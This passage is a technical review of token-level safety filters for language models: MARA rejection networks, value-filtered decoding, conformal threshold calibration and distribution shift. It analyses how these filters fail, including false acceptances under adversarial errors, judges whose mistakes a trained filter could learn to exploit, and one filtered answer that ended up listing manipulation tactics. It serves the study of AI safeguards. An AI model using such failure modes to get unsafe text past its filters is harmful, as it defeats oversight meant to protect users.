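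At a complete dead end, Z is zero, so the program needs a fallback. Einbinder and colleagues draw a fixed number of candidates from the base model, and if all of them fail, their program takes the one with the highest estimated value. All the candidates can fail even when good tokens exist. With Z = 0.1 and ten draws, this happens about 35 per cent of the time. Even then, the chosen token is probably a fairly typical one.

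If MARA's network rejects every other candidate token, the program accepts the last one, which is the least likely in the set. With 50 candidates, that token's base probability cannot exceed 2 per cent and is usually far lower. The program accepts this token regardless of the network's output, so it may also be the most harmful in the set.

Zhang and colleagues say that this fallback keeps generation going and balances quality with diversity. This seems to conflict with their reason for trying likely tokens first, which was to avoid broken sentences. Proxy-RLHF's threshold works better here because it forces the most likely remaining token.

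The worst cases, forced choices from sets of four or more candidates, must be fairly rare, at least with Llama 3.2-1B. With that model, over 95 per cent of acceptances fell on the first three candidates, so these cases can account for at most 5 per cent of positions, or ten tokens in a 200-token answer. Forced choices from smaller sets are less of a concern because the forced token is the second or third most likely.

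MARA also can't take back a forced token, though some other methods can. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes a method that goes back a variable distance after an error, most often to a recent point where the base model was uncertain. An ordinary filter returns only to the position just before the error.

### Distortion in constrained generation

The best measurements of this distortion come from constrained generation, where a program forces a model's output to follow a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. The usual method is a hard filter that removes any token that would make valid text impossible. None of these experiments used a learned rejection model. The filter checks tokens against a grammar and needs no training, so the experiments isolate the effect of filtering one token at a time.

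In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a filter, it complied about 90 per cent of the time. When they added a grammar filter that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 per cent. The model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the filter then forced it to write 00000, a string it would hardly ever have chosen otherwise. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that picks every digit at random. With the filter, the model writes 00000 half the time, although it is only one of 17 equally likely valid strings.

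Nie and colleagues measured the gap with Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On small sets of valid JSON strings, the distance between the filter's output and exact conditioning ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On strings of 16 balanced brackets, it was 0.996.

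The bracket figure comes from an extreme task, because the unfiltered model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string. The JSON results are probably a better guide to ordinary use, though even there the sets contained at most 24 strings in the main comparison. A safety filter on open-ended answers allows far more texts, and its distortion depends on how much the values of the surviving tokens differ.

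### Correcting the distortion

One way to correct a filter is to estimate the missing values from earlier attempts. ASAp, an algorithm by Park and colleagues, starts as an ordinary hard filter. After each text, it records how much of the base model's probability led to invalid continuations and lowers the weight of the prefixes that led to them. For example, after writing 00000, it can correct its overestimate of that branch's probability. With enough samples it converges on exact conditioning, but its first sample is no better than the ordinary filter's.

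In tests on Mistral-7B with 2,000 samples per problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples on one programming problem, compared with 12 for the ordinary filter. On another problem, ASAp converged slowly and produced 69 correct samples, while the ordinary filter produced 363 because its bias happened to favour the model's most likely answer.

Nie and colleagues state that computing the values exactly is intractable for grammars in general, and rough estimates may not be enough. In a second test on the bracket language, looking one token ahead reduced the total variation distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, while exact values reduced it to 0.014. They also derive an error bound for a single step. If the estimates are off by at most δ and the surviving tokens have an average value of v, the distance is at most δ ÷ (v − δ). This bound guarantees very little when v is small. For an error of 0.05,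 it is 0.07 when v is 0.8, but 0.85 when v is 0.109, as in the A and B example.

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, combines training with whole-text rejection. It trains a copy of the model to write texts that are likely to pass, then discards complete texts that still fail. In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text, which it did unprompted about once in 435 attempts. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, and its output lay 0.633 nats from exact conditioning. (This divergence averages over the ideal distribution's texts.)

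A simple rule that inserts "amazing" as the last token if the word hasn't appeared by then produced output 6.06 nats from exact conditioning. The unmodified base model is log 435, or 6.07 nats, away by the same measure, so forcing the word at the end brought the distribution almost no closer. MARA's fallback also forces a token late but, unlike this rule, doesn't guarantee that the result passes.

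GUARD does not keep the base model frozen, and neither does *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains a model while the grammar filter is active. Sequential Monte Carlo leaves the model unchanged. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for controlling language models. The method generates several texts in parallel and gives each a weight. With a hard filter, it multiplies each text's weight by Z at every step. From time to time it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones.

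Multiplying by Z cancels the factor of 1/Z that the filter introduced. In the A and B example, texts that begin with A get an average weight of 0.01, and those that begin with B get a weight of 1. With many texts in parallel, the share that begins with A falls from 90 per cent to the correct 8.3 per cent.

Computing Z exactly means checking every token in the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling avoids this by estimating Z from the tokens it rejects, and never tries the same rejected token twice in a step. They compared the ordinary filter with a corrected version that wrote five texts in parallel, using Llama 3.1-8B models:

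| Task | Base model | Hard filter | Filter with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating goals for a planning program | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

The figures are accuracies, except for the molecules, where they measure drug-likeness. The hard filter improved on the base model in every task, so its distortion did not outweigh its benefits. The correction helped a lot in the first two tasks and perhaps slightly with database queries, where the confidence intervals overlap. The correction took about two and a half to five times as long.

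Lipkin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the last two tasks to the quality of the check, which allows a token only if the text can still be completed validly. Such a check prevents dead ends, but not the kind of skew that Park and colleagues found, because their grammar check had the same property. The scores for these tasks may not reflect a skew among valid texts.

A rejection network could supply the acceptance mass for the same correction, but its mistakes would then count twice. If it wrongly accepts nearly everything, Z stays close to 1 and the text keeps nearly all its weight, while a harmless text loses half its weight at any step where the network wrongly rejects half the probability. The program would tend to copy the wrongly accepted text and drop the harmless one, so a correction that works well with an exact grammar could favour prefixes where the network is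 too lenient.

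## Judging a text before it is finished

A rejection model has to accept or reject each token before the text is finished. It therefore has to estimate V, the value of the prefix that the token would create. V is the chance that the finished text will be acceptable if the base model writes the rest.

For a complete text, V is 1 or 0. At any earlier point, it is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the next token is equally likely to lead to a value of 1.0 or 0.6, the value now is 0.8. Individual tokens can raise or lower the value, but the expected change is zero when tokens are sampled from the base model, which makes V a martingale.

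Computing V exactly would require summing over every possible ending, so practical systems estimate it. The easiest way is to score the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, though that score may not be a good estimate of V.

### Reward models on unfinished text

ARGS takes this shortcut. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the usual training does not justify it. They treat a text's score as the sum of contributions from each token. Training on complete texts determines only the total after the last token, and countless sequences of contributions add up to that total. In the extreme case, the score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to its final value. Such a reward model could rank complete texts perfectly and still give a token-level method no guidance before the last token.

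The theorem describes what training permits, which may not be what it usually produces. A network that can recognise a good summary can probably judge half of one to some extent. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries, ten complete and ten cut to each of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model's choices matched theirs 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the time on the cut summaries, and 80 per cent on the complete ones. That fits the theorem, but with only ten pairs at each length the difference could be chance, and the two people may also have been partly guessing.

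Later measurements are more favorable to scoring unfinished text. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens of an answer correlated at 0.81 with its scores for the whole answer. This figure is inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts.

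Both results show that a reward model's early scores predict its later ones, but not that either score is correct. Comparing whole openings is also easier than a rejection model's task, where the candidates share a prefix and differ by one token.

Rashid and colleagues developed a method called PARGS, which trains a reward model directly on prefixes to score them better. Preference data rarely includes judgments of unfinished text, so PARGS gives each prefix the judgment people made about its complete answer. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the first ten tokens of A count as better than the first ten of B, and the same applies at every other length.

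A full-text reward model that had not guided PARGS gave its summaries of Reddit posts an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and −0.11 for ordinary sampling. In dialogue, the lead of PARGS over ARGS was too small to distinguish from chance. The summary results support training on prefixes. They are also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the theorem, that full-text reward models score prefixes arbitrarily, because ARGS beat ordinary sampling by a wide margin, although some of that gain may come from greedy decoding.

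Other researchers have since tried to make early and late scores agree. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) drops training examples in which the two scores conflict, and gives short prefixes less weight because they are harder to judge. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model so that its scores along a text behave like values. When the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the answer begins "It is", the score dips, then rises sharply at "Rome". Adding "also known as The Eternal City" causes another dip and a partial recovery. The score falls while a mistake is still possible and recovers once the mistake has been avoided, as a forecast should.

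### The average ending or the best one

PARGS also has a flaw, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) show with a small example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose the best answer beats answer B, and B beats answers C and D, which begin with the same tokens as the best answer. That shared opening wins only one of its three comparisons with B's opening, so PARGS scores it lower than B's. This happens because the score depends on how often each opening leads to a losing answer in the dataset, even if the opening also leads to the best answer.

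Rashid and colleagues raise a similar objection to controlled decoding, which scores a prefix by estimating the average reward of the base model's continuations. For example, after one prefix, the base model writes an answer with reward 6 or an answer with reward −6, with equal probability. After another, it always writes an answer with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer. Rashid and colleagues argue that the base model's probabilities should not determine a prefix's value, because the base model is what one wants to improve. Their alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best possible ending. It trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions.

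For a safety filter, the average seems the better choice. Almost any prefix can still end in a refusal, so a filter that scored each prefix by its best ending, as FaRMA does, would reject very little. The highest of many learned scores also tends to be an overestimate. But the average is biased too, because it is taken over the endings the base model would write without further filtering. If later filtering reliably steers the text to the answer worth 6, a value of 0 is too low.

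### Filtering with the true value

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, a hard filter that scores each token by the value of the new prefix, which is the average score over its possible completions. The filter rejects tokens that do not meet a threshold c. They prove that filtering with the true value never makes the finished text less safe on average.

Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and lead to values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The value before the choice is 0.60 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.90. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the third token, and the average over the other two is 0.87 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.97.

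The proof applies this reasoning at every step, working backwards from the end of the text. A prefix that passed the filter has a value of at least c. Any token the filter removes leads to a value below c, and therefore below the current average, so the average of the remaining tokens can't fall. If the prompt's value is below c, every surviving token leads to a value of at least c, so the average rises.

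The filter would be perfect if it used the true value V. A finished unsafe text has a value of 0, so a filter with any threshold above 0 rejects its last token. The filter also can't get stuck after accepting a prefix, because V is an average and at least one next token must therefore lead to a value at least as high as the current one. The theorem thus assumes a lot, since anyone who has the true value already knows, at the last token, whether the text is safe.

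### A limit on disturbed texts

A cautious filter also interferes with texts that would have turned out fine. The value of a safe text can dip below c on the way, for instance when an answer describes a scam before explaining how to avoid it. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. If a fraction p of the base model's answers to a prompt are safe, then

P(V ever falls below c, given that the text ends safely) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

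With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the bound is 0.25 × 0.111, so the filter would disturb at most about 2.8 per cent of safe texts.

The proof uses the odds that the text will end badly, (1 − V)/V. In this example they start at 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 9. For V to fall below 0.2, they must rise above 4 to 1, which is 36 times their starting level. The odds divided by their starting level equal a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text so far among unsafe texts divided by its probability among safe ones. Among texts that end safely, this ratio is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 36 chance, or 2.8 per cent, of ever reaching 36.

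The guarantee weakens quickly as the threshold c rises. For the same prompt, the bound is 11 per cent at c = 0.5 and 44 per cent at c = 0.8, and it guarantees nothing once c reaches p. The formula also holds for a mix of prompts if p is the overall share of safe texts. If that share is 86 per cent, the bound at c = 0.2 is 4.1 per cent.

### When the value is an estimate

Both results depend on the value being a true average of what follows. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that a learned estimate may not have this property. For example, it might drop whenever a text mentions a drug and recover a sentence later, regardless of how the text ends. The likelihood ratio computed from such an estimate is no longer a martingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Even if the estimate wrongly dips below the threshold at only one token in a thousand, independently each time, it will disturb 18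 per cent of safe 200-token texts.

The safety result can also fail. For example, two equally likely tokens might have true values of 0.55 and 0.45, with a threshold of 0.5. If the model estimates these values as 0.49 and 0.51, the filter removes the better token and keeps the worse one. The expected value falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so the text would have been safer without the filter.

Einbinder and colleagues give three examples of safe answers that became unsafe under their filter, but they don't report how often this happened. In one example, a user asked how to manipulate people emotionally. The base model's answer warned against it, while the filtered answer promised to help readers prevent manipulation and then listed the tactics.

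### Hard filters and exponential reweighting

The main alternative to a hard filter, used in controlled decoding, multiplies each token's base probability by exp(λV) and rescales, where λ sets how strongly V affects the result. Under this rule, an error in V changes every token's probability a little, while with a hard filter the error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

Suppose that every estimate is within η of the true value. Einbinder and colleagues calculate how far the errors could move each method's next-token distribution in the worst case, measured by total variation distance. For exponential reweighting, the distance is at most

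tanh(λη/2)

With λ = 5 and η = 0.2 this is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. For the hard filter, the answer depends on the tokens within η of the threshold. Let M₊ be the base probability of tokens whose true value is at or just above c, and M₋ that of tokens just below it. The worst case is the larger of

M₊/Z and M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋)

where Z is the acceptance mass under the true values. The first expression covers errors that remove good tokens, and the second covers errors that let bad ones in.

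If no token has a value between 0.3 and 0.7, errors of up to 0.2 have no effect on a filter with c = 0.5. With Z = 0.9, M₊ = 0.1 and M₋ = 0.05, the worst case is 0.11, well below 0.46. But if every token lies within 0.2 of the threshold, with half the probability above it and half below, the worst case is 1, because the filter could accept exactly the tokens it should refuse. The hard filter is therefore more robust when tokens are clearly good or clearly bad, and reweighting is more robust when many are borderline. A small λ also makes reweighting robust, but only because it then changes the token probabilities very little. At λ = 0.2 the bound is 0.02, and the rule can't change the odds between two tokens by more than 22 per cent.

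In the same paper's simulations, false acceptances were more common when many tokens had values near the threshold. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a threshold of 0.55 and most of the base probability on values near 0.4, adversarial errors of 0.1 made 86 per cent of the filter's choices false acceptances. Random errors of up to 0.1 made 27 per cent false acceptances. When the probability sat in two clusters, around 0.2 and 0.8, the rates were only 28 per cent for adversarial errors and 5 per cent for random ones, even though the errors were twice as large. The filter's choices still had a higher average true value than those of reweighting in all ten set-ups tabulated. Larger adversarial errors can remove this advantage, which in the two-cluster case lasted only up to errors of about 0.32. Part of the advantage is built into the comparison, because the filter required each token to reach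 the threshold, while reweighting only had to reach it on average.

### Calibrating the threshold

Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from held-out examples, to restore a guarantee for learned estimates.

1. The base model writes answers to fresh prompts, and they keep those that a judge calls safe.
2. For each safe answer, they record the lowest estimated value at any token. The filter would disturb the answer only if this minimum is below c.
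3. They pick a limit α on the share of safe texts to disturb, and choose the highest threshold that respects it, with a small correction for the size of the sample. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, at most 42 may have a minimum below c.

The filter then disturbs a new safe text with probability at most α, even if the estimate is poor. This guarantee requires the new text to come from the same source as the held-out texts. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the probability can exceed α for a particular set. A poor estimate still reduces safety, because it forces the threshold down.

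This limits false rejections but not false acceptances. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the reverse procedure for filters that check proposed actions. The filter is calibrated on unsafe examples, which limits the chance of accepting a new unsafe action. If applied to text, even that limit would not cover what the program writes in place of a rejected token.

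### Tests on three safety datasets

The value estimator in the experiments is a three-layer network on the base model's hidden state, similar to MARA's but trained on a different signal. Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, had Llama 3.1-8B label each finished answer safe or unsafe, and trained the network to predict that label from every token. It makes sense here for each token to inherit its answer's label, because the answers come from the base model itself and the average label after a given prefix is the value of that prefix.

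The experiments used three base models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared value-filtered decoding with ARGS, controlled decoding and a token-level version of CARDS, all using the same value estimator. Value-filtered decoding stayed closest to the base model's answers on all three datasets. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better, though it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The share of safe answers it disturbed closely followed α.

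These are the results on HH-RLHF with up to 40 draws per token, in per cent:

| Limit α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers unchanged | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 4.5 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 9.5 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 68.0 |

The unfiltered model was harmless 84 per cent of the time. The fallback, used when every sampled token fails, became common only at the strictest setting. The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge counted complying with a harmful request as helpful and refusing it as unhelpful, so some of the drop is what a safety filter should produce.

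The first row is the most surprising. The filter changed about 17 per cent of answers. If the 5 per cent limit held, safe answers account for only about 4 points of that, so the filter must have changed roughly four fifths of the unsafe answers. Yet the harmless share did not rise, so interrupting an unsafe text is evidently easier than turning it into a safe one. The samples are small, with a standard error of nearly 3 points on the harmless share, so some improvement may be hidden. A low threshold would also explain the result, because it lets the text continue from prefixes that will probably end badly.

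The network's value estimates ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one about 94 to 96 per cent of the time, even from the first quarter of the text. The estimates were much less accurate as probabilities. The average gap between the predicted and the observed rate of safety was between 0.13 and 0.20, so η = 0.2 in the worst-case formulas is realistic. Part of the gap probably comes from the training loss, which weights unsafe examples more than twice as heavily as safe ones. That weighting alone would turn a true value of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.79. Calibrating the threshold compensates for a uniform shift like this, but not for errors that differ between tokens. The ranking test compares different answers, so it doesn't show how well the network ranks candidate tokens for the same position.

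Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the estimates. At five noise levels on three datasets, their filter gave harmless answers more often than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, which they present as evidence of robustness. The filter kept most of its benefit, but the test shows only that it was safer at these settings, not that noise affected it less. They ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, where it barely changes the base model's probabilities, so noise had little benefit to remove. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's harmless share fell from 93.5 to 87.5 per cent at the highest noise level, while controlled decoding's was 79.5 per cent both with and without noise.

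The evaluation shares a weakness with MARA's. Llama 3.1-8B both judged harmlessness in the tests and supplied the labels that trained the value estimator, so answers that exploit the judge's mistakes would count as safe. The judge agreed with human labels on 256 of 280 examples (91 per cent) after Einbinder and colleagues had adjusted its instructions to improve agreement. The risk is probably smaller than with MARA, because the value estimator learns to predict the judge's verdicts on ordinary base-model text and never trains on text selected to score well with the judge. A separate reward model also rated overall quality, and value-filtered decoding had the best balance between that score and similarity to the base model.

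The paper's stated limitations include the need for a trained value estimator and a held-out set of safe answers, which many developers won't have. The method also treats safety as a yes-or-no property of the finished text. The paper suggests extending it to graded rewards and to several objectives at once, but doesn't test either extension.

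## Inputs the rejection model was not trained on

Conformal calibration, like most tests of a rejection model, assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls this the stationarity assumption and notes that it can fail once a classifier is in use. For a rejection model, it can fail in four ways:

- Users ask about topics that the training prompts did not cover.
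- The rejection model's own earlier decisions lead to prefixes that it rarely or never met in training.
- A developer updates or replaces the base model, which changes the hidden states that the rejection model reads.
- The text is in a language or format, or of a length, that the training data lacked.

### New prompts

Unfamiliar prompts seem to do less damage to a reward model than unfamiliar answers. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model trained on English by having it choose the better of two summaries. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices are right.

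| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

One likely reason is that both answers share a prompt. If a strange prompt shifts both scores by the same amount, the difference between them and the resulting choice stay the same.

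A rejection model with a fixed threshold doesn't have this protection. Suppose an unfamiliar topic lowers all its value estimates by 0.2. The model still ranks the candidates correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it rejects every token whose true value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The mild result for prompts may therefore not apply to rejection models.

MARA's gains carried over from its training dataset to two others, but all three consist of risky questions. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) ran a harder test by leaving whole topics out of the training of a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The model still recognised most unsafe prompts on the missing topics. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2 per cent. A request to reproduce a chapter of a novel contains no alarming words, which may be why training on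 topics such as violence or fraud didn't help. The test covered only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts on new topics the model would mislabel as unsafe.

How a reward model computes its score also affects how well it handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that compute the score from a language model's hidden state with "implicit" ones, which derive it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data. The hidden-state models performed better when the answers were paraphrased or translated, while the implicit ones did about as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' greater dependence on wording. Training an implicit model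 to score one answer higher may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens.

MARA's network also takes hidden states as input, so it may share some of this robustness to wording. However, Razin and colleagues trained the whole language model along with the scoring layer, whereas MARA's network uses hidden states from a frozen base model.

### Prefixes created by earlier decisions

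A rejection model affects its own later inputs. Once it accepts an odd token, the base model continues from there, and the rejection model has to judge text that may look like nothing in its training data. (For a reward model trained on complete answers, any unfinished text is already unfamiliar.)

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has the same problem. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees few examples of a car halfway off the road. If it makes a small mistake and drifts there, it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. If the program errs in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, then

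total cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The chance of a first mistake at any particular step is at most about ε. In the worst case, the program never returns to familiar situations after that, and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to T mistakes in total, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of mistakes is about ε × T(T + 1)/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 20 mistakes in 200 steps and 80 in 400. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected totals would be 0.2 and 0.4.

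Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. They also prove a better bound for a program whose error rate is ε in the situations that it creates itself:

total cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

Here u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the total grows in proportion to length. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

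A rejection model meets one assumption of the quadratic result, since its decisions determine what it sees next. Whether it meets the other, that it trains only on situations another policy produced, depends on the method. MARA trains by reinforcement learning on texts that its own decisions produce, and it has no expert to copy. Einbinder and colleagues' value estimator learns from unfiltered base-model text and then judges filtered text, which is closer to the case that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

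A hard filter that seldom rejects anything can't create very unfamiliar prefixes. If it removes 0.1 per cent of the probability at each of 200 steps, no prefix becomes more than 1.22 times as likely as under the base model, so an average error rate of 1 per cent on base-model text can't exceed 1.22 per cent on filtered text. If it removes 10 per cent at each step, the factor is 1.4 billion, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

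The quadratic result is also about the number of mistakes, which hardly matters for some harms. If one wrongly accepted token is enough to ruin an answer, what matters is the chance of making any mistake. Until its first mistake, the rejection model sees only prefixes that a perfect one would have produced, so this chance is at most Tε and grows at most linearly with length. Compounding adds mistakes to texts that already contain one, without making such texts more common.

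How much worse the output gets depends on whether the base model can recover. It will probably write a normal next sentence after a clumsy phrase. But after "Here are the steps:", most of its probability is on tokens that continue with the list, so the rejection model has to find one of the few that lead elsewhere.

There is some evidence that a scorer can remain reliable under this kind of shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was rewarded with a judge's estimate of the probability that its answers were correct. The judge's calibration data did not include this model's answers, which changed during training, but the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. However, the judge scored complete answers to questions with an answer key, which is much easier than deciding whether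 an unfinished answer will turn out to be harmful.

### Moving a rejection model to another base model

Zhang and colleagues present MARA's rejection model as portable, meaning that a developer can train it with one base model and use it with another. This is a demanding test because the rejection model has learned what each number in one base model's hidden state means, and the same position may not mean the same thing in another.

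The table shows preference rates against the unaided base model on 199 SafeRLHF prompts, in per cent:

| Base model in use | Its own rejection model | One trained on Llama 3.1-8B | One trained on Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +39.70 | – | +1.51 |
| Llama 3-8B | +33.67 | +27.14 | +18.09 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +11.06 | +17.09 | +4.52 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +4.52 | +4.02 | +3.02 |
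| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +17.09 | +14.07 | – |

On Llama 3.1-8B, replacing its own rejection model with the Mistral one cuts the gain from 79 net wins to 3. The reverse swap seems to lose almost nothing, as Mistral-7B-v0.2 gains 4.02 per cent with the Llama rejection model and 4.52 per cent with its own.

That second comparison is weak evidence, however, because there was little native gain to lose in transfer. The native network had 43 wins and 34 losses, or 9 net wins, and the transferred network had 8 net wins. The native gain has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it may be no gain at all.

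Averages over all three datasets are more informative. On the Mistral models, the Llama network gained 8.3 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for the native networks. On the two Llama models, the Mistral network gained 16.1 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the native networks. So the Mistral network gained more after transfer, but its gain was a much smaller share of the native networks' gain.

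Zhang and colleagues conclude that MARA has strong cross-model compatibility, with average gains of 13.82 per cent on SafeRLHF, 13.91 on BeaverTails and 17.87 on HarmfulQA. These averages include results for both networks on the base models they were trained with. Without those results, the averages fall to about 11.2, 11.8 and 13.7.

Two other details make the results hard to interpret. The native gain for Mistral-7B-v0.3 on SafeRLHF is +17.09 in the main results but +9.05 in the transfer results. This difference is unexplained and larger than several of the transfer effects. Zhang and colleagues also gave helpfulness twice as much weight in the reward for the Mistral networks as for the Llama networks, so moving a network between the families changes both the base model and the training objective.

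The Mistral network did much better on Llama 3-8B than on Llama 3.1-8B, which is also odd because the two Llamas are closely related. Perhaps the models organise their hidden states more similarly than one would expect, or part of the gain may come from MARA's loop itself, which tries the most likely tokens first regardless of what the network has learned. A control that accepts and rejects tokens at random would help separate these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include one.

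The Beaver models supplied the training reward and also judged these comparisons, which limits what can be concluded from either direction. A network whose learned exploits of Beaver's errors still worked on a new base model would count as a successful transfer. The difference between +39.70 and +1.51 may arise because the native network judged Llama text better than the Mistral network did, or because only the native network had learned to exploit certain Beaver errors.

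### Updates to the base model

A new version of the same base model also changes the hidden states, though usually by less than a change of family. In MARA's transfer results, the network trained on Llama 3.1-8B kept about four fifths of the native gain on Llama 3-8B, averaged over the three datasets. The Mistral-7B-v0.3 network kept only about a quarter on v0.2 and two fifths on v0.1, but that network also had the unexplained weak result on its own model.

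In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise toxic online comments from a language model's hidden states. They then froze the classifier and simulated updates by adding noise of size σ to the test inputs. Without noise, the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 85 to 90 per cent of the time. At σ = 0.028, it did so 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80 per cent confident in 72 per cent of its errors.

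Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as turning the hidden state by about one degree, which looks wrong for their Gaussian noise. They add noise to each of the hidden state's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. The hidden state has length 1, so this noise turns it by about 31 degrees. Half as much noise, which turns it by about 17 degrees, did little harm, so the classifier was much less fragile than the one-degree figure suggests.

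They also report a collapse when they moved every hidden state in the same direction. This is puzzling because such a shift changes all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect their ranking. They acknowledge that real updates may look different from any of these disturbances. Their advice to retrain the classifier after every update is still sensible, and retraining a network as small as MARA's takes little compute. However, the need to retrain removes some of a rejection model's advantage over fine-tuning.

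### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier can be confident about an input that is nothing like its training data, because its confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between classes. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. For example, a sum of 2 might give 88 per cent confidence in the right class. If noise adds or subtracts 4, the sum becomes 6 or −2, and the classifier is 99.8 per cent confident in the right class or 88 per cent confident in the wrong one. Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by saying that noise flips the sign of the sum at random but does not systematically make the sum smaller.

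A network with several layers can learn a curved boundary, but training shapes its output only where there are examples. If the network uses ReLU units, as many do, its output eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the data. Unless the output is constant along that path, the model's confidence approaches 100 per cent as inputs get farther from the data.

Reward models that compare two answers can behave differently. LeVine and colleagues also scrambled text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. When they scrambled the answers lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence dropped too, and calibration ended up better than on intact text. Confidence here depends on the difference between two scores, and two pieces of gibberish probably get similar scores. The good calibration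 isn't worth much, because a model that is right half the time and 50 per cent confident is well calibrated and useless. (LeVine and colleagues also caution that the original preference may no longer hold for such text.)

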